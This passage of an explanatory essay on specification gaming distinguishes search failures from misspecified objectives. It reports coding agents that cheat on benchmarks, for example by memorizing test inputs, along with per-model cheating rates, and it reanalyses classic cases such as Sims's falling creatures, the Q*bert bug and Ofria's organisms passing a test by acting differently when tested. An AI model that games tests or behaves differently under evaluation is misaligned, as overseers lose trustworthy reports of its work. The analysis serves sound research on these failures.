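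The result is easiest to interpret for the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, because a perfect player can always solve them given enough turns. But Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. With very few guesses, even the best honest player sometimes loses, while a player who reads the solution always wins. The exploit then has a higher average score, so changing the difficulty affects the score comparison as well as the search.

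#### Longer programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied larger programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents could see tests of individual features, such as each command of a database, while hidden tests combined these features. Every task had a reference program that passed both sets of tests.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, almost matching the reference, but did worse than it on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. In one extreme case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Many other failures were programs whose features worked separately but not together, and these may be unfinished work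 rather than deliberate cheating.

The larger gaps come partly from thinner test coverage. The shortest tasks had an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the longest had 54 tests for 45,600 lines. The longest tasks therefore had about nine times as much code per test, which made exploits easier even as the intended solutions became harder.

More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Once a program passes all the visible tests, the objective is flat, so making the features work together doesn't raise the agent's score. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none closed them completely.

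#### When harder tasks bring less cheating

Difficulty can also make an exploit harder to carry out. *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on the impossible versions of hard tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the code before it can find a shortcut. In the simple model above, h is zero on the impossible versions, and e falls as the original tasks get harder.

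*Countdown-Code* (2026) found something similar on solvable tasks. It trained small language models with reinforcement learning, then measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. For every model, that share was lower on LeetCode than on the easier HumanEval problems, and it never exceeded 14% on LeetCode. A lower cheating rate on harder tasks therefore doesn't rule out a flaw in the tests.

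*Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. Weakening this pattern cut cheating from 97% to 39%. Weakening a pattern for impossible tasks cut it only to 80%, and weakening one for tasks that are hard but progressing cut it only to 77%. These results suggest that difficulty is not always what triggers cheating, and that a model making progress on a hard task may be less likely to cheat than one that is stuck.

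#### Comparing models and tests

Comparing different models on the same tests also shows how much the search contributes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined apparent passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. Claude Fable 5 broke the rules in 36 of 49 passes, and its successor, Fable 5.1, in 4 of 36. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol broke them in 71 of 104 passes and GPT-6 Astra in none of 96. The tests accepted rule-breaking solutions throughout, so the drop came from the models.

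The same model also cheats at different rates on different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated on the impossible tasks, cheated in 11.2% of cases in *CheatBench* (2026), the lowest overall rate of nine agents. Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the Tracker's rates as ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. A single cheating rate therefore can't show how much of the fault lies with the tests and how much with the model.

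Such rates are also hard to measure when a model can pass without cheating. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs, and in one experiment gave them internet access but forbade cheating. A majority of nine language-model judges found cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the models had looked up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

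Some tasks look solvable but are accidentally impossible because their tests reject reasonable solutions. A high cheating rate on such tasks is weak evidence of how well a model searches for honest solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that studying the failures of strong agents exposed 39 faulty tasks that an inspection of the task files had missed. The maintainers rewrote the instructions, kept the tests unchanged, and had each repaired task solved afresh from the new instructions to check that an honest solution could pass. On the corrected benchmark, the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks.

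## Examples that mix both failures or resist classification

A score comparison needs an agreed objective, an example of what the designers wanted, and a setting in which to score that example. In the cases below, at least one of these is missing or in dispute, so the same behavior can reasonably be classified as either a search failure or misspecification.

### Falling over instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that controlled their joints. To get creatures that could travel over land, he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving.

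Lehman and colleagues classify this story, in which creatures evolved to fall rather than walk, as a case of a misspecified fitness function. But they explain it by saying that falling is simpler to evolve than walking, which could be just as true of a search failure. They give no scores for a falling creature or a walking one, and even if they did, the classification would depend on the length of the trial.

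A creature can fall only once. If the fall moves it d meters and the trial lasts T seconds, its average speed is d/T. A creature that walks steadily at w meters per second averages w in a trial of any length. Falling therefore scores higher only if

d/T > w, or equivalently T < d/w.

Here are some invented numbers for a fall of 4 meters and a walker that covers 0.3 meters per second:

| Length of trial | Average speed, falling | Average speed, walking | Verdict if evolution returns the falling creature |
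|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.80 m/s | 0.30 m/s | Misspecified |
| 10 seconds | 0.40 m/s | 0.30 m/s | Misspecified |
| 60 seconds | 0.07 m/s | 0.30 m/s | Search failure |

The verdict changes when the trial lasts about 13 seconds. It also depends on the walker used for comparison, since one that walks at 0.5 meters per second would beat the fall even in a ten-second trial.

A longer trial doesn't fully solve the problem, because Sims's creatures evolved their bodies as well as their movements. A rigid tower that topples over moves its center by about half its height, so it beats a walker if its height is more than twice the distance the walker covers during the trial. Against a walker moving at 0.3 meters per second, the tower must be taller than 6 meters in a ten-second trial and 36 meters in a one-minute trial. Unless something limits height, a tall enough tower will win. Longer trials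 also increase the reward from other exploits, such as riding a bicycle in circles.

Sims instead ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's center of mass stopped sinking, and only then began scoring. Towers had already collapsed by that point, so falling earned nothing, and evolution went on to find creatures that crawled, hopped and shuffled.

The patch produced the walkers that had been missing as reference solutions, although its success doesn't show whether the original objective was deceptive or misspecified. Scoring those walkers and the towers on the original ten-second measure would answer that for Sims's experiment, and repeating the comparison with other trial lengths would show how much the answer depends on trial length.

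### Two accounts of the Lego reward

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. While they were designing the reward, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead.

Krakovna and colleagues use this as their first example of specification gaming. They describe the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm isn't touching the brick. On that account, flipping and stacking score about the same, because the bottom of a stacked brick and the bottom of an upside-down brick are both one brick's height above the table. The upside-down brick may score slightly more, because it rests on its studs. The objective doesn't favor stacking, so it is misspecified.

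The full reward that Popov and colleagues published is different. An attempt lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and each step earns points according to where the brick is:

| State of the brick | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Neither lifted nor stacked | 0 to 0.125, rising as the fingers approach the brick |
| Lifted at least 3 centimeters | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the brick approaches the stacking position |
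| Stacked | 1 |

An arm that never stacks the brick can earn at most 150 × 0.5 = 75 points. According to Popov and colleagues, policies that average more than 100 points stack reliably. Stacking therefore earns more than flipping under this reward, so an arm that kept flipping the brick would be a case of search failure.

Neither account settles what happened in the original run. Popov and colleagues blame the flip on a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. Turning the brick over could raise that point without lifting the brick. They don't say whether that version also included the reward for stacking. If it rewarded only grasping, a flipped brick could earn as much as a lifted one, and the objective was misspecified. If it also gave one point per step for stacking, stacking still earned the most under the full objective, and flipping was a local optimum.

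Another of their failures looks more like deception. The arm held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. Suppose holding the brick earns 0.25 points per step, a stacked brick earns 1 point per step, and putting the brick in place takes four steps that earn nothing. The arm gives up 1 point during those four steps but is ahead after two steps with the brick stacked. With 100 steps left, stacking earns 96 points and holding earns 25. With only five steps left, stacking earns 1 point and holding earns 1.25, so the length of the trial matters here too.

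The training results also suggest that the search was often the obstacle. Rewarded only for grasping and stacking, the arm slowly learned to grasp but did not learn the full task. When Popov and colleagues began some practice runs with the brick already in the gripper, the same reward produced some policies that could stack.

To classify the flip, someone would have to recover the faulty reward code and use it to score recordings of a flip and a stack. The best policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, so they provide a good reference for the comparison.

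### The goal, the formula and the code

The Lego dispute is about which formula the researchers used. Even when everyone agrees on the formula, "stated objective" can mean the goal the designers want to achieve, the formula they write down to measure it, or the code that scores each candidate, including any simulator it relies on. A solution can rank high under the code but low under both the goal and the formula.

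#### The aircraft brake

An arresting system stops an aircraft by catching it with a cable attached to two drums of tape. In the version that Feldt (1998) describes in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, a program sets the brake pressure after every 10 meters of cable, and an evolutionary algorithm evolves these programs. The formula adds up penalties on four criteria:

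- stopping too far from the target distance, or failing to stop within 335 meters;
- putting a force of more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or tape;
- slowing the pilot by more than 2.8 g;
- pulling on the hook harder than the aircraft's structure can bear.

The total covers 25 simulated landings, and a perfect program scores zero. Feldt warned that the evaluation software had to be free of errors, because every evolved program depended on it.

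Feldt's own simulator had such a flaw. Evolution quickly produced programs with near-perfect scores that would have been useless on a runway. According to Lehman and colleagues, these programs caused a force so large that the number overflowed and the computer recorded it as zero. Feldt, however, writes in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002) that the programs returned "not a number", a special value for undefined results such as 0/0, and that the simulator mishandled it. This was possibly because most programming languages treat any greater-than comparison with this value as false, so a check for a force above 360 kilonewtons would not detect a problem.

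On either account, the verdict depends on which layer counts as the stated objective:

| Stated objective | Exploit | Working brake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: stop aircraft safely | Fails | Succeeds | Search failure |
| Formula: penalties for the true forces and distances | Large penalty | Small penalty | Search failure |
| Code: penalties the simulator calculated | Zero or close to it | Usually above zero | Misspecified |

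The problem was hard, so a working brake would seldom get a perfect score. The best of 80 programs in the published experiment failed 392 of 10,000 test landings.

The search received only the scores the code produced, so the code is the right layer for deciding whether the search failed. By that standard, the objective was misspecified. The other two layers show what to repair. If the formula ranks the solutions correctly and the code does not, the designers should fix the code. To do this, Feldt traced a single simulated landing, which exposed the fault, and then checked the simulator for others before starting again. If the formula itself ranks the solutions incorrectly, the designers should change the formula, because even a perfect simulator would reproduce the wrong ranking.

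The brake may also have had a gap between goal and formula. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, analyzed 400 evolved programs and found clusters of failures caused by too much force on the hook. The official requirements gave the maximum hook force only for certain combinations of weight and speed, and the clusters were just below those combinations. Feldt asked whether the client wanted limits defined only at those combinations or a limit that depended on weight and speed throughout the range.

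#### A million points in Q\*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method to train neural networks to play the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. Each round, the method makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays one game with each, and combines the 50 best into the next network.

One network finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The platforms blinked, the game didn't move on to the second level, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. Lehman and colleagues report that the previous record was around 24,000.

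Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with the same settings and tested each in 30 games. The networks' average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The first network beat the old record by using the bug. The other two fell well short of the record, so the search had missed higher-scoring play. The same objective and method therefore produced both failures. Stahlberg and Byrne measured a similar mixture in machine translation, where beam search usually missed the highest-scoring translation, and that translation was often empty.

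Even the first network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 games. Those eight games account for nearly all of its high average, while its typical game went badly. If the researchers had compared networks by their median scores, the bug would not have helped this one.

The choice of layer matters here too. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use Atari games to test learning algorithms want high scores, so finding a loophole is a good sign. If that is the goal, the million points are a success. If the goal is to play Q\*bert as its makers intended, the code gives the highest score to the wrong behavior. The score also depends on how the search reads it. The on-screen counter starts again after 99,999, which happened many times during the exploit. A search that read only the final counter, instead of adding up the points as they came in, could have given the same game almost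 any score below 100,000.

Another network repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a known bug that prevents the game from counting the player's death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player does lose a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points to win it back. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, the game works as written and its scoring rules are at fault, as in CoastRunners, whereas a bug would put the fault in the code. A recording that shows the number of lives left would show which explanation is correct.

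Designers can tell an error in the code from an error in the formula by calculating the score in a second, independent way. For example, they could replay a landing in another simulator, or the same moves in another version of the game. Jia and colleagues did this for robot plans by comparing predicted costs with real ones.

### When there is no example of the intended solution

Designers often use a search because they don't know what a good solution looks like. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch and a group of physicists searched for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the buckyball, a hollow ball of 60 atoms. The search scored arrangements with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next result broke another law of physics,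 and they ended the collaboration.

Nobody had an example of the new structure, but the ordinary buckyball could serve as a reference. A rough count shows how 60 atoms at a single point might score better. Each atom in a buckyball bonds with three neighbors, which makes 60 × 3/2 = 90 bonds. Sixty atoms at one point form 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 pairs. If the model mistakenly gives each pair even a tenth of the energy benefit of a bond, the single point gets the benefit of 177 bonds, almost twice the buckyball's 90.

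The physicists could have checked this by calculating the buckyball's energy. If the buckyball scored worse than the single point, the model was misspecified, and if it scored better, the search had failed. Neither result would show whether a new structure existed.

#### Rocks nobody believed in

A geological problem is harder to classify because even the designers can't identify the right answer. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard measure in geology, based on how the waves align. Evolution found layouts that scored very high but were chaotic piles of angular rocks, which an expert dismissed as impossible to take seriously.

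The true layout was unknown, so nobody could compute its score. It might have scored higher than the piles of rocks, in which case the search had failed. Or the piles might have fitted the echoes as well as the true layout did, because different layouts can produce similar echoes.

An artificial problem with a known answer would separate these possibilities:

1. An expert draws a realistic layout.
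2. A simulator calculates the echoes it would produce.
3. The search tries to reconstruct the layout from those echoes.
4. The researchers score both the expert's layout and the search's result.

If the expert's layout scores higher, the search needs improvement. If an absurd layout scores at least as high, the fitness function leaves out something the expert knows about real rock, and a better search won't fix that. The test is only as reliable as its simulator, which should include realistic noise. Drilling at the real site would give firmer evidence, but only for the places drilled.

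#### Walking on its elbows

Sometimes designers decide they like an odd solution. A team led by Cully wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg. They used MAP-Elites to collect the fastest gaits in simulation, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team expected the category in which no foot touched the ground to stay empty, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

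Lehman and colleagues list the elbow-walking robot among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and Sims's falling creatures under misspecified fitness functions. Both satisfied the measure as written in a way nobody had planned, but the robot's designers could accept the result. Elbow walking might help a robot with six damaged feet, but it would be useless for a robot carrying a camera on its back. The gait would be equally fast in both cases, so you can't tell from its score whether it is wanted.

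The category also depended on when measurement began. The simulation excluded the first few tenths of a second so that the robot's starting position wouldn't count. This allowed an unusual solution to qualify, although Sims had used a similar settling period to get rid of an unwanted one.

Krakovna and colleagues place such results on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say they have no objective way to tell the undesirable ones from the desirable ones. When the designers have a definite purpose, though, they can test the solution against it. Here, they could disable a real robot's feet and see whether the elbow gait moves it.

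A failure is harder to classify when the results change what the designers want. Some of Feldt's brake programs were gentler on the pilot but worse at stopping the aircraft in time, and others were the reverse. Feldt suggested that the developers might ask the client to relax the limit on deceleration, or ask whether light, fast aircraft would ever need the brake. None of his 400 programs broke the limit on cable force, so he also suggested that a weaker and possibly cheaper cable might be enough.

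If the designers revise their requirements, a program that fails the old ones might pass the new ones. To detect such a change, they could write down which of several sample outcomes they would accept before running the search, then judge the same outcomes again afterward. If they would have rejected a solution from the start, the objective left out something they already wanted. If they reject it only after seeing the results, their goal has changed, and the objective may have described the old goal well.

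### Organisms that "played dead"

Charles Ofria's experiment used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete to survive. They had no fitness function, so there was no single score to compare. An organism that performed certain tasks ran faster and therefore made more copies.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Ofria tried to stop organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study only how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

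The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

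That seems a high price, but a mutant faced the test only once and its descendants kept the advantage. Suppose such an organism leaves, on average, 1.5 times as many descendants per generation as one that never does the task. If half of these mutants fail the test, the expected size of the mutant line relative to an ordinary line after n generations is

0.5 × 1.5ⁿ.

This is 0.75 after one generation, 1.125 after two and 3.8 after five. The mutant lines are ahead from the second generation on.

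If the test is treated as the objective, this case is closer to misspecification. It isn't deception in the technical sense, even though the organisms misled the test. An organism that really copied itself no faster than its parent and one that slowed down only during the test would both pass, and natural selection in the main environment then favored the faster one. But passing the test was only half of what determined success, and no part of the experiment rewarded the resistance to mutation that Ofria wanted to study.

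It is useful to measure how fast the same organisms copy themselves in both environments. A large difference shows that the test no longer measures what happens outside it. Ofria's final fix used only the main environment. It tracked copying rates along each family line as the organisms ran and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### Goal misgeneralization

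A test environment can also be too similar to the training environment to reveal a fault. Even if the reward function ranks every outcome correctly, an agent may earn nearly the maximum reward in training and still do the wrong thing in a new environment. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it experimentally in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they called it an objective robustness failure.

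Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

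The reward function was correct, since it gave points for the coin and nothing for reaching the end. The search hadn't failed in the usual sense either, because running to the right collected the coin in training as reliably as looking for it would have. The problem appears only when someone scores the agent in new levels as well:

| Failure | Agent's training score, compared with the reference | Agent's score in new settings, compared with the reference | Usual repair |
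|---|---|---|---|
| Search failure | Lower | Usually lower | Improve the search |
| Misspecification | The same or higher | Usually the same or higher | Change the objective |
| Goal misgeneralization | About the same | Lower | Vary the training settings |

A low score in new settings doesn't establish the third diagnosis, because the agent may have lost its skills there. Koch and colleagues therefore counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin. They say an agent has a different objective only if saying so helps to predict its behavior. The CoinRun agent meets this test because we can predict what it does by assuming that it aims for the right-hand end, but no such description fits an agent that moves at random.

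#### Whether it is really a third failure

CoinRun is arguably an ordinary case of misspecification. If J is the average reward over the training levels, an agent that runs right scores the same as one that seeks the coin, and a tie counts as a fault in the objective. Krakovna and colleagues also include the training environment in the task specification. If J instead covers levels with the coin in other places, the coin seeker scores higher and training failed to find it, which seems like a search failure.

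The separate label is still useful because it leads to a different repair, which is to change the training levels. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels, the agent missed it less often as the share rose. A new reward function isn't needed, and longer training on the same levels gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin.

Suppose a coin is worth one point and an agent that always runs right misses half of the randomly placed coins. If 2% of the levels have random coins, its average training score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, compared with 1 for a perfect coin seeker. The training objective now favors the coin seeker, though only slightly. If training still produces an agent that always runs right, that is a search failure.

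Like the CoinRun agent, the networks that exploited the alternating food and poison relied on a pattern in their training environment. But their designers could already see in training that the networks weren't learning which items were poisonous, whereas the CoinRun agent did nothing wrong in training.

#### Keys, chests and yellow stars

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to its reward as if it were the goal. In another of Koch and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent put off opening the last chest to collect keys it couldn't use. Marklund and colleagues traced similar behavior to rewards for intermediate steps, but this agent was rewarded only for opening chests.

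In the last example, even a score from the new setting wouldn't settle whether the agent made a mistake. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. This is a mistake if the designers wanted gems, but not if they wanted yellow objects, and the training reward fits both. The designers would have to decide which they meant, then add training mazes in which the yellow object and the gem are different objects.
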